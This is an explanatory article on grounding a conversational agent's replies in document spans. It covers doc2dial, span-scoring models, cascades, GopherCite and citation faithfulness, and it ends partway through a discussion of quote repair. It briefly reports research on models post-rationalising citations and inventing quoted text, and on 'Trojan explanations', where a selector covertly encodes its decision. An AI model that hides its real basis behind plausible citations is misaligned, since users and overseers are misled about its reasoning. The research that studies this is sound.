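# Grounding a conversational agent's replies in document spans, and what span-selection accuracy shows

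## What it means to ground a reply in a span of a document

In document-grounded dialogue, a software agent should base its replies on a given document, such as a government web page or a product manual. Some agents also point to the exact words that support a reply, so that a person or a program can check the reply against them. Those words are the grounding span, which is one continuous stretch of text, usually between a clause and a few sentences long.

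Suppose a government page about passports contains this passage: "A passport issued to a child under 16 is valid for 5 years. You cannot renew a child's passport. When it expires, apply for a new one." A father tells the page's agent that he is applying for his nine-year-old daughter's first passport and asks how long it will last. The agent replies, "Her passport will last five years." Given only this reply, he can trust the agent or read the page himself. If the agent also shows the span that supports its reply, which is the first sentence of the passage, he can see that the rule covers his daughter and check the answer in a few seconds.

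If he then asks whether he can renew it after that, the agent has to work out from the earlier turns what "it" is, and the right span is now in the next sentence. In span selection (also called span prediction or knowledge identification), a system is given the conversation so far and the document, and has to find the grounding span for the next reply. Researchers score the system by comparing its choice with the gold span, the one that a dataset records as right for that turn. It is not obvious how far a high score shows that the agent's replies are well grounded, meaning both that the document supports them and that the agent drew them from it.

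*A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the field fairly narrowly. The document is fixed in advance, and finding it in a larger collection is out of scope. The field includes both question-and-answer sessions about a text and looser chat about one. In either case the system has to select evidence, the survey's term for the segments of text that hold the information for the reply. Much of the relevant research comes from a neighboring field, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches a collection for passages and then writes an answer from them, often with citations. Most of those experiments involve single questions, so applying their results to conversation takes some care.

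### Why point to a span at all

An agent could cite the whole page, as the UK government's chat tool does. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance, each answer links to the pages the tool used, which makes the answer "simple" to double-check.

How simple depends on the page and on the reader's patience. For LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the UK's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked the tool whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a winter heating payment. The tool answered with a confident no. But the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with some other income could well owe the money. The reply did go on to suggest checking, and it linked to the right guidance. LITRG's worry was that people would stop at the first line, and its advice was to follow the links and read the guidance so as not to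 miss key conditions. A quoted sentence about total income, right beside the "no", might have exposed the gap. (It might not have, if the tool had quoted a sentence with only the threshold in it.)

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and quotes its evidence word for word. They argued that people can judge faster and more precisely whether the evidence supports the answer when they are given a specific quote instead of a link to an entire web page. This mattered to them in practice because they were paying raters to make that judgement. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, objected that bare links leave users to do the mental work of verification. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation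 Generation*, raised the possibility that a cited document is on the right topic but contains no evidence for the claim.

Dialogue researchers have hoped that grounding replies in spans would also make systems easier to understand. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *doc2dial*, a dataset of about 4,800 conversations over public-service web pages, called span prediction for the agent's replies "a very important step towards building explainable conversational systems". Wu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *DIALKI*, a span-selection model, wrote that selecting spans in long documents can help with interpretability and in settings where a person stays in the loop. For example, a call-centre worker who sees the relevant line can decide for herself what to tell the caller. These are stated aims, and the papers' experiments measure how well models pick spans and write replies, but do not test whether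 anyone understands the system better as a result.

The average page in doc2dial has 888 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), divided into 73 short spans. A reader given a correct pointer to a span can skip nearly all of the page.

Most research on citing evidence has worked with coarser units than spans. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that 43% cited evidence at the level of whole documents and 40% at the level of paragraphs. Another 12% cited sentences and 2% cited individual tokens, although the use of these finer levels was growing faster. Anthropic's *Citations*, which documents a feature of its commercial Claude models, describes replies that include the exact passages cited and, for plain text, their character positions in the document.

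A single sentence is often not enough to support a reply, which is a serious objection to making spans as short as possible. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long documents cut into chunks of between 1 and 32 sentences and asked for answers with citations. They compared chunk sizes only where the citations covered about the same total amount of text, so that longer chunks had no advantage from including more. Citation quality was lowest with chunks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight. The best size beat the finest by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Had the passport page read "It is valid for 5 years", the father would also have needed the sentence before to know what "it" meant. An automated judge scored the citations, so the result does not settle what suits human readers, but it is evidence against assuming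 that the shortest span is best.

A span of sensible length makes two checks easy. A reader can compare the reply with the span, since both are short, and a program can run a verbatim check, which searches the document for the quotation word for word. If the reply gives only a link to a page, someone has to find the relevant passage before either check is possible.

### Four questions about the same span

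One can ask four questions about the sentence under the agent's reply about the passport: does it exist in the document, is it the gold span, does it support the reply, and did the model use it? A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others.

Whether the quoted span exists in the document is the easiest question to settle. If the agent had displayed "Children's passports last for five years" as a quotation, the verbatim check would fail, even though the paraphrase is accurate. Kartáč and colleagues ran this kind of check on six models that answered veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles. The share of excerpts that appeared word for word on the cited lines was 93.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.5% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the misses were formatting differences or accurate paraphrases, but over 14% of Mistral Small's excerpts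 contained invented text.

A system that picks a start and an end position in the document, instead of typing out a quotation, cannot fail in this way. Similarly, Anthropic guaranteed valid pointers for its citations because software extracts the quoted text from the document. On the open web, the cited source may not exist at all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval still made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

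Suppose the dataset's gold span for this turn covers two sentences, the one about five years and the one about renewal. The agent's choice then fails a strict comparison, although the father has everything he needs. A careful reader doesn't always choose the gold span, either. For doc2dial, software selected the span first and a paid writer then composed the turn around it. Yeginbergen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, extract the gold spans for two of their three datasets and then reviewed the results by hand. Agreement with the gold span is therefore agreement with a record made in this sort of way, which may be very good and still leave out other spans that would have worked as well.

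Citing the right spans is still demanding. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields, one method in that study scored 82.5 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 32.7 for citing the right spans.

A span supports a reply if the span, read alone, establishes what the reply asserts. For the father's question it does. But suppose the agent adds, "Her passport will last five years, and then you can renew it." The span still exists and may still be the gold span, but it doesn't support the second half of the reply, which the next sentence on the page contradicts. Menick and colleagues required their raters to count an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true, without any extra information.

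A span can also fully support a false reply, as it would if the government changed the rule last week and nobody updated the page. GopherCite had a version of this problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw wrong answers from models, where it could find real quotations for false claims.

The remaining question is whether the model used the span. Children's passports last five years in Britain, the United States and many other countries, and a language model's training data will contain that fact many times. The model may therefore write "five years" from parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training rather than what it reads in the document, and only then look for a sentence on the page that agrees. The father sees the same reply and the same span as before, and the span still exists, matches the gold span and supports the reply. But the model did not use it, and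 would still answer "five years" if the 5 on the page were changed to a 3.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalisation for when a model already has an answer and then finds a document that agrees with it. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that statement. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have post-rationalised. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened from the reply and its citation alone.

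The father probably doesn't need to care today whether the agent relied on the page or on memory, because he has a correct answer and the sentence that proves it. The agency that runs the agent has more reason to care, because one day it will change the rule and update the page. An agent that relies on the page will then change its answer, but one that relies on memory may not, even though both would have passed every check of support until then. Wallat and colleagues give a different reason. Documents in law and medicine can be so complex that it is hard to check whether they support an answer, and people need to know whether the model actually worked from them.

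Menick and colleagues stated that their method did not try to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the model's claim. Four years later, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) still describes the causal influence of cited documents as a critical, unverified assumption.

### The trouble with "faithfulness"

Papers use the word "faithfulness" for both support and use, sometimes without saying which they mean. Kartáč and colleagues measure faithfulness by whether the excerpts support the claim, as do Yeginbergen and colleagues. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the claim and has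 a causal link to it, and they criticize earlier work for applying the terms inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both senses, output that the input supports and an explanation that reflects the model's reasoning.

A high faithfulness score can mean that the replies agree with their sources, or that the model used the sources to produce the replies. Calling the first "support" and the second "use" avoids the confusion. "Faithful grounding" can then mean that the span supports the reply and the model used the span to produce it.

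### Which studies bear on which question

A string search can check whether a span exists in the document. Benchmarks measure whether it matches the gold span, using exact match (the share of turns on which the two spans are identical) and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Shortcut tests then check whether a model needed to read the text to score well. To find out whether spans support the replies, researchers have people or another model compare them, while studies of readers show whether ordinary users make that comparison at all. Testing whether the model used a span requires changing what the model reads and running it again to see what changes. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) pasted four words from a model's own answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, between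 9% and 15% of the citations they tested moved to the doctored passage, although the original passage was still available. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was small, so the rate may not carry over to stronger systems. Those systems still need this kind of experiment because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020, people cannot tell from an explanation whether it reflects the model's reasoning, and gold labels record what people think the model should have done.

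## How a model learns to pick the span

A span selector learns from conversations in which every turn already has a gold span. For doc2dial, Feng and colleagues had software choose each span before anyone wrote the turn. This avoided the noisy labels that people tend to produce when they mark the supporting text in real conversations afterwards.

### Spans first, words second

The data came from 487 documents on American public-service websites, covering social security, veterans' benefits, driving licences and student aid. Software split each document into spans averaging about twelve tokens, and some sentences contained several spans. It then linked the spans in a graph, using clues such as page layout and connecting words. Some spans contain the solution to a user's problem, and others contain the conditions under which a solution applies.

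A program used the graph to generate what Feng and colleagues call a dialogue flow, an outline of a conversation without the wording. Each turn in the outline has a role (user or agent), a dialogue act (such as asking a question or replying to one) and a span. The program drew spans at random from a pool of candidates, which it updated after every turn so that the conversation would not return to points already settled. It also followed some rules of ordinary conversation, such as having the user answer next when the agent asked something.

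An outline for the passport page might begin with an agent question based on the words "issued to a child under 16", which a writer could turn into "Is the passport for someone under 16?" About 70 writers did this work for $1.50 to $2 per conversation. Each wrote both sides of a conversation from start to finish, which tended to be faster and give more coherent results than playing one role across many conversations. Writers could reject a turn they found impossible to write, and they rejected about 4% of the turns in a sample of 700 outlines. Some seem to have forced their wording to fit an awkward span instead, since they were paid the same either way.

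The finished dataset has 4,793 conversations and about 62,000 turns. In a quarter of the agent's turns, it asks a question instead of answering. A model that selects the span for the agent's next turn must therefore predict, before any of the reply exists, whether the agent will answer or check a condition first, and which condition. Feng and colleagues treated this as a separate task from finding the span behind something the user has already said, and their baseline model did much worse at it.

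Doc2dial had several forerunners. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar et al., 2016) contains over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with a segment of the passage as its answer. *QuAC* (Choi et al., 2018) turned this into a conversation between a student, who asks about a Wikipedia section without seeing it, and a teacher, who has to answer with excerpts from it. *CoQA* (2018) has free-form answers, each with a span from the passage as its rationale. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan et al., 2018) moved to social chat, where the person playing the agent picked one Wikipedia sentence, or none, as the basis for each turn.

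### A start, an end and a product

The baseline model for doc2dial comes from question answering. It uses BERT, a language model that takes text and returns a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. Each vector depends on the surrounding text as well as the token itself, so the vector for "it" in "When it expires" can carry information about a passport mentioned in the previous sentence.

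The input is the dialogue history, placed where the question would normally go, followed by the document. Feng and colleagues tried the last two turns and the whole history, in time order and with the newest turn first. The whole history helped slightly when the newest turn came first and hurt badly in time order. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that software often cuts off the end of a long query, which is where the newest turn sits in time order.

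BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, and most doc2dial documents are longer than that. The baseline therefore splits each document into overlapping windows and gives BERT each window together with the dialogue history. Because of the overlap, a span cut off at the edge of one window will usually appear whole in another.

The method for scoring tokens comes from *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model. Training adds just two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If T_i is BERT's vector for token i, the token's start score is the dot product S·T_i (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). Its end score is E·T_i. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

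P_start(i) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_k exp(S·T_k)

P_end(j) = exp(E·T_j) / Σ_k exp(E·T_k)

During training, the model sees the gold span, which starts at some token s and ends at some token e. The cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log P_start(s) − log P_end(e)

If the model gives the gold start a probability of 0.5 and the gold end 0.4, the loss is 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. It would be zero if both probabilities were 1. Training adjusts S, E and all of BERT's weights to reduce the loss. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two gold boundaries, a different span that would have supported the reply equally well counts as an error, just as an irrelevant one does.

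Often a window does not contain the gold span. The training target for both the start and the end is then the first position in the input, which holds a marker instead of document text. The model learns to select this marker when a window doesn't contain the answer. *BERT* uses the same method for questions that the passage doesn't answer. The model returns the best real span only if its score exceeds the marker's by a set margin.

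The model scores every span with start i and end j, where j ≥ i, by its probability, P_start(i) × P_end(j). Adding the raw scores, S·T_i + E·T_j, ranks the spans within a window the same way, because the logarithm of the product is that sum minus a constant. But the constant differs between windows. Probabilities add up to 1 even in a window with no good candidates, so a poor span there can get a high probability. Feng and colleagues pooled the raw scores from all the windows before choosing a span.

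Suppose the father has heard that his daughter's passport will last five years and asks whether he can renew it after that. The gold span is the second sentence of the passage, "You cannot renew a child's passport." Suppose also that the model assigns these invented start probabilities: 0.10 to "A" at the beginning of the first sentence, 0.50 to "You" and 0.35 to "When". The end probabilities are 0.08 for "years", 0.40 for "passport" at the end of the second sentence and 0.47 for "one" at the end of the third. Other tokens share the remaining 0.05 in each case.

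| Candidate span | Start × end | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.10 × 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Second sentence | 0.50 × 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Third sentence | 0.35 × 0.47 | 0.165 |
| Second and third together | 0.50 × 0.47 | 0.235 |

The model picks the second and third sentences together. It finds the right start but gives "one" a slightly higher probability than "passport" as the end. Multiplying the start and end probabilities doesn't account for whether the two belong together. The error is harmless to the father, since the extra sentence tells him to apply for a new passport, but in other cases the resulting span is nonsense.

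### Fewer candidates and joint scores

*Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) gives an example of a nonsensical answer. Asked for the name of the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, a BERT model put high probability on the boundaries of both "little boy" and "fat man", the Nagasaki bomb. Its top answer started at "little boy" and ran through the next sentence to "fat man". The model gave this span a probability of 33.3%, and the correct answer, "little boy", 32.15%.

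Their remedy is to score each start and end as a pair, with one softmax over all the pairs. In the passport example, suppose a joint model gives 0.39 to the second sentence, 0.35 to the third and 0.11 to the two together. The probability of starting at "You" is still 0.39 + 0.11 = 0.50, and the remaining pairs can be given probabilities that keep every other start and end probability in the example the same. But the second sentence is now the most probable span. Unlike the product, the joint model can represent "You" and "one" as likely boundaries that are unlikely to occur together.

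Fajcik and colleagues examined 200 SQuAD questions on which two models gave different predictions. One model predicted the start and end of the span independently, and the other was also trained with a joint score. In 10 of the 200 cases, the independent model chose a long span that contained several possible answers, which the other model never did. This error therefore accounts for a small share of the differences.

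Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2021), from RWTH Aachen University, applied this idea to doc2dial in *Cascaded Span Extraction and Response Generation for Document-Grounded Dialog*. They were competing in a shared task, where every team works on the same data, and made three changes to how the baseline chooses spans.

The simplest was to restrict the candidates. The contest's gold spans always started and ended at the boundaries of phrases into which the dataset's software had cut the documents, so the team applied the softmax only to tokens at the start or end of a phrase. A document of average length, 888 tokens, has 394,716 possible spans. If it has 73 phrases, only 2,701 spans begin where a phrase begins and end where one ends. The restriction removes fragments such as "renew a child's", but not the merged pair of sentences in the passport example, which begins and ends at phrase boundaries.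 The restriction brought a small, consistent gain in exact match. Some of that gain presumably comes from knowing where the dataset's boundaries lie rather than from finding evidence better. A new document would also have to be cut into phrases before the method could run on it.

The team's second change was to score starts and ends jointly with a biaffine classifier, which Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, had used to work out which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. Yu, Bohnet and Poesio (2020), in *Named Entity Recognition as Dependency Parsing*, adapted it to spans, in their case the names of people, places and organisations. Two small networks first turn the vectors for the start and end tokens into new vectors, h_i for a start at token i and g_j for an end at token j. With a single type of span to find, the score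 of the pair is then

score(i, j) = h_iᵀ U g_j + w·[h_i ; g_j] + b

Here U is a matrix of learned weights, w is a learned vector, [h_i ; g_j] is the two vectors concatenated, and b is a constant. The middle term scores the start and the end separately, much as the baseline does. The term with U multiplies every feature of the start by every feature of the end, so it can raise the score of a pair that fits together and lower the score of one that doesn't. If every weight in U were zero, the score would just be separate start and end scores added together, and the model would again pick mismatched pairs.

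On doc2dial, the biaffine version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) ranked the gold span first slightly less often, but had it among its top five more often. Training was also unstable, and the team could not get a large version to work. There may have been less to gain on doc2dial than on SQuAD.

Thirdly, Daheim and colleagues averaged several models. Their ensemble combined a large RoBERTa model, a large ELECTRA model (ELECTRA is another relative of BERT) and a smaller RoBERTa model with the biaffine classifier. Each model m gives a span its own probability, and the ensemble takes a weighted sum:

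P(span) = Σ_m w_m P_m(span)

The method is called Bayesian model averaging, and here the weights come from a softmax over the logarithms of the models' F1 scores on held-out data. Exponentiating a logarithm gives back the original number, so each weight is the model's F1 divided by the sum of all the F1 scores. The three models' F1 scores were within four points of each other, so the weights are nearly equal and the method is close to a plain average. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, because a span that only one model scores highly will tend to lose to one that all three score fairly well.

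### DIALKI: the passage first, then the span

Sliding windows cut a document at arbitrary points. Some earlier models instead processed each sentence separately, which loses the context needed to understand a sentence like "It is valid for 5 years." For DIALKI, Wu and colleagues divided each doc2dial page at its section titles, which gave about eight passages per page. Their model first picks a passage and then picks a span inside it.

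The model processes one passage at a time, along with the document's title and the dialogue history, newest turn first. A marker is placed at the start of the input, before each dialogue turn and before each span of the passage. BERT's vectors for these markers summarize the whole input, each turn and each span. An extra layer then adjusts each span's vector based on the latest turns, and a learned gate controls how much each turn counts. If the father has just asked about renewal, the vector for the sentence on renewal can change to reflect that.

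From these vectors, DIALKI computes a probability for each passage and, within a passage, a probability that each span is the beginning or the end of the right stretch. These boundaries are whole spans, not tokens, so the model has a phrase restriction built in. The main loss has three parts, each of them minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct choice:

L_next = L_passage + L_begin + L_end

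Wu and colleagues added an auxiliary task, used only in training, in which the model predicts the passage and span that each earlier turn in the conversation was based on. The loss for this task, L_hist, has the same three parts, averaged over the earlier turns. The idea is that knowing which parts of the document the conversation has already used should help the model find the next one. Choi and colleagues had found a pattern of this kind in QuAC. When they divided each section into twelve chunks, the answer to the next question was most often in the same chunk as the last answer or in a neighbouring one.

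In doc2dial, the history may also help because the program that wrote the outlines avoided going back to settled spans. A model could learn to exploit that rule, whether or not real callers behave that way. The model kept most of the benefit without a full set of labels, using gold spans for a random half of the agent's earlier turns and none for the user's.

A last term, L_adv, is meant to make the model robust on unfamiliar documents. During training, the method searches for the small disturbance to the input's word vectors that changes the model's predictions most, and penalises the size of that change. The full loss is

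L = L_next + α L_hist + β L_adv

where α and β set the weight of the added terms. The best values for doc2dial were 1 and 5.

At inference, DIALKI takes the most probable passage and considers every run of up to five consecutive spans in it. It scores each run by adding the begin and end probabilities, whereas the baseline multiplies them. Adding penalizes a run less for having one improbable boundary. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score higher than 0.45 and 0.45 when added, but lower when multiplied. If DIALKI chooses the wrong passage, it can't select the correct span, because it doesn't search the other passages.

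### Generating the span, or tagging it

A generative language model can select a span by writing it out as text, without start and end scores or any other separate component for locating it. In *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained such a model, CausalDD, starting from the language model T5. Given the document and the dialogue, CausalDD writes the evidence and then the reply. The training loss is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the gold evidence and reply.

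Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on two million partly artificial dialogues, then on doc2dial. Half of the dialogues came from Wikipedia, where they treated sentences from an article as the agent's turns and used a model to generate the user's turns. The other half came from Reddit threads with links to web pages. For these, they paraphrased a real reply and inserted the paraphrase into the linked page as evidence.

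Zhao and colleagues also added two terms to the loss in this stage. One penalises the model if its output changes when irrelevant sentences are added to the document or removed from it. The other removes the evidence from the document and penalises the model if it still gives a high probability to the original evidence and reply. This second term is unusual because it directly trains something like reliance on the evidence, since the model should no longer produce the reply once the evidence is gone. Zhao and colleagues took slightly better benchmark scores as a sign that it worked, but this is weak support because a model could score better without relying on the evidence any more than before.

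Prompting avoids this training. In the same study, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a description of the task, two worked examples and a new case, and told it that the evidence had to be the exact string in the document, including spaces and punctuation. GPT-3.5 often failed to stick to the document. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but any model that writes out the span can still change the wording, so its quotations need to be checked word for word against the document.

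Small models that mark text instead of writing it are still in use in 2026. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on questions about computational linguistics papers. They prompted four language models, including GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6 35B, to return word-for-word evidence from a chunk of a paper. They also trained a 150-million-parameter token classifier based on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT that can take in 8,192 tokens at once, which is enough for nearly every chunk.

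The classifier takes the question and the chunk and estimates, for each token, the probability that the token is part of the evidence, without using start and end vectors. Tokens above a threshold of 0.2 count as evidence, and neighbouring ones form a span. This tends to produce scattered, tiny fragments, so a clean-up step drops spans shorter than 10 characters and merges spans with gaps of at most 20 characters. The classifier can mark no spans for a question or, unlike the baseline for doc2dial, several separate ones.

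The small classifier's training labels came from Qwen, one of the language models in the comparison. The team generated questions from 2,000 papers, retrieved chunks for them and had Qwen mark the evidence. This gave about 21,000 training examples, roughly half of which had no evidence to mark. The classifier had a higher word-level F1 than any of the prompted models, including Qwen, and took about half a second per chunk on an ordinary processor. It was also better at leaving irrelevant text unselected. Human annotators found no evidence in 53 of the 100 test chunks. The classifier returned nothing for 60 chunks, while Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged broader selections, returned nothing for only 35. The test had just 20 questions. It also did not involve conversation, so a classifier for dialogue would still have to learn what "it" means when the father asks whether he can renew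 it.

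## How the reply is tied to the span

A system can select the right span and still write a reply that isn't based on it. Whether this can happen depends largely on how much of the document the model that writes the reply receives, and on whether the system selects the span before or after writing the reply.

### Writing from the span alone

In a cascade, one model selects a span and another generates the reply from it, without access to the rest of the document. Daheim and colleagues built a cascade for doc2dial by combining their span selectors with BART, a language model that generates one text from another. BART received the dialogue so far, the document's title and a span, which was the gold span in training and the selector's choice in use.

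The team compared the cascade with a baseline that gave BART the whole document. They scored both with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a reply overlaps with a reference reply in short sequences of words. Here, a paid writer wrote the reference reply. On the validation data, the baseline scored 32.9 and the cascade scored 41.5. Using the gold span instead of the predicted one, the cascade scored 46.2.

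Part of the cascade's advantage comes from the baseline's input limit. BART could take in only 1,024 tokens, and the documents averaged 991 by BART's tokenizer, before adding the dialogue. The baseline therefore often lost the end of the document, and sometimes the relevant passage with it. A current model could read the whole document, so the gap might well be smaller today.

The 4.7 points between the predicted and gold spans are the price of the selector's mistakes, since a writer that sees only the wrong span has nothing to correct it with. Daheim and colleagues tried to soften this by letting the writer draw on the selector's five best spans. For each next word w, the model averages over the spans s, weighted by the selector's probability for each:

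P(w) = Σ_s P(s) · P(w | s, dialogue, reply so far)

This scored 38.4, while a cascade that relied on one selector's top choice scored 39.6. It would also have made the reply awkward to check, because there would be no single span to show.

BLEU can't establish that a span supports a reply, because sentences with opposite meanings can share most of their wording, as "You can renew her passport" and "You cannot renew her passport" do. In this dataset BLEU probably also rewards copying, because the paid writers wrote each turn around the gold span.

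### Is a cascade faithful by construction?

In a cascade, the writer sees only the selected span of the document, which is a reason to think the reply comes from that span. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) made the same argument for text classifiers in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. In their system, FRESH, a model trained on whole texts scores the importance of each token. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of the text, called the rationale, and a separate classifier learns to label the text from the rationale alone. Jain and colleagues held that the rationale is a faithful explanation because the classifier sees no other text. On film reviews, the restriction lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.95 with the whole text to 0.94 with 30% of it.

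The argument establishes something narrower for a dialogue cascade than for a classifier that chooses between two labels, because the classifier has much less room to add things. If the span is the sentence about five years, the writer can't have copied anything from the sentence about renewal. But it still has the dialogue, the title and everything it learned in training. It might add that both parents must sign the application, which the span doesn't mention. It might also write "five years" from what it learned in training, without using the span.

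BART may have learned the content of some documents during fine-tuning. The contest's final test added a domain of unseen documents, which suggests that the other test conversations were about documents already used in training.

The selector is another weak point, because it reads the whole document and doesn't show why it chose a span. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not readily show why it had selected a particular rationale. Suppose the passport page also had a sentence giving adults ten years. The selector's choice between the two sentences would determine the answer, and the writer would only have to rephrase the chosen one. The selector might choose the children's sentence because the father mentioned a nine-year-old, or just because it comes first on the page, and the father would see the same span and reply either way.

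*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a more troubling version of this, the dominant selector, which bases its decision on one part of the text and then passes on a different part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. The paper also describes "Trojan explanations", in which the selection encodes the answer in a way no reader would think to look for. For example, a selector could highlight the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one, so that the predictor could use the position of the highlighted words and ignore the words themselves.

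To see whether such signals exist, they trained a new classifier to guess a system's decisions from the pattern of selected positions, without the words. On film reviews, where chance was 50%, it scored 69% for a system that trained its selector and predictor together and 54% for FRESH, which trains them separately. As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, this shows only that the design doesn't prevent the predictors from relying on the signal, not that they did.

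Joint training can create misleading signals even when the dataset has none. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on an essentially random 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they held little real evidence of the reviewer's opinion. The 95% accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so the first predictor had presumably learned accidental patterns. In joint training, the selector can then learn to supply more of those patterns. In one example, which Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the whole rationale for a positive review was a full stop.

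Daheim's cascade is less prone to this problem because its selector learned from gold spans and its writer was trained separately, so training never rewarded a private code between them. The main remaining objections to calling it faithful are that the writer may draw on memory instead of the span, and that the selector's reasons for choosing a span are hidden.

Some systems let the model read more than the selected spans when it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, prompted Google's Gemini to select relevant spans from several documents, group them into planned sentences, and write each sentence from its group of spans, which then served as its citation. The prompts marked the selected spans but also included the rest of each document up to its last selected span.

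Human annotators found that the spans fully supported 94.4% of the sentences in answers to questions, but only 79.9% of those in summaries. Of the 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a marked span or in an adjacent one. Facts from the surrounding text seem to have leaked into the output. A strict cascade, which gives the generator only the selected spans, would prevent this, but some spans might make no sense without their context.

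### Quoting while writing

A single model can also write the reply and the quotation in one pass. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to write a claim, the title of a source and a quotation from it, with special punctuation around each part. Once the model opened a quotation, it could continue only with text that matched the source exactly. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

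Because the claim comes first, the probability of the output splits into two factors:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

The model wrote its answer before the quotation, so the quotation could not have shaped the answer, though the documents the model had been given could have. This order leaves plenty of room for post-rationalisation. CausalDD, a dialogue model, writes its evidence before its reply, so the evidence can influence the reply, but the model can still draw on the rest of the document.

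GopherCite's quotations indirectly affected which answer it returned. The system generated up to 64 candidate answers, each with a quotation, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the best. This model was given the quotation but not the full document, so a poor quotation could cause an answer to be rejected.

Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. These rates rose to about 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. Much of this performance came from choosing among candidate answers. When the same model's first answer was used instead, the rate on the factual questions was 50%.

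Requiring exact quotes did little by itself to ensure that they supported the answers. Menick and colleagues prompted the underlying Gopher model, without training it for the task, to answer the explanation questions and quote under this constraint, and raters accepted 21% of the results. In another version, Gopher wrote only an answer, and software then found the source passage closest to it in wording. Raters accepted 42% of those results, although this version also had eight attempts to choose from.

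The GopherCite team acknowledged that quotations have limits as evidence. Supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require listing every president's occupation, but GopherCite could offer only one quotation. A real quotation can also be cherry-picked, as when an answer cites a study that several others have failed to replicate. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the company's slogan.

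### Constraining the quotation or repairing it

Yeginbergen and colleagues returned to this design in 2026 with FullCite, which requires a document identifier and a word-for-word snippet after every claim. They tried three ways of getting two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to produce these citations. The simplest was to ask for them in the prompt and rely on the model to follow the instruction.

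Another was to constrain the output with a finite-state automaton, a simple program that tracks whether the model is generating a claim, an identifier or a snippet. At each step it rules out every token that would break the format and, inside a snippet, every token that doesn't continue a passage from the document. On the passport page, a snippet that begins "You cannot" can continue only with "renew". If it has reached "is valid for", the next token has to be "5", even if the preceding claim is that the passport lasts ten years. The father would then see a false claim next to a true quotation that contradicts it, so he could at least spot the error.

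The remaining method lets the model write freely and repairs the snippet afterwards. If the snippet doesn't exactly match any text in the cited document, software replaces it with the most similar passage from that document. Similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.7 worked best.

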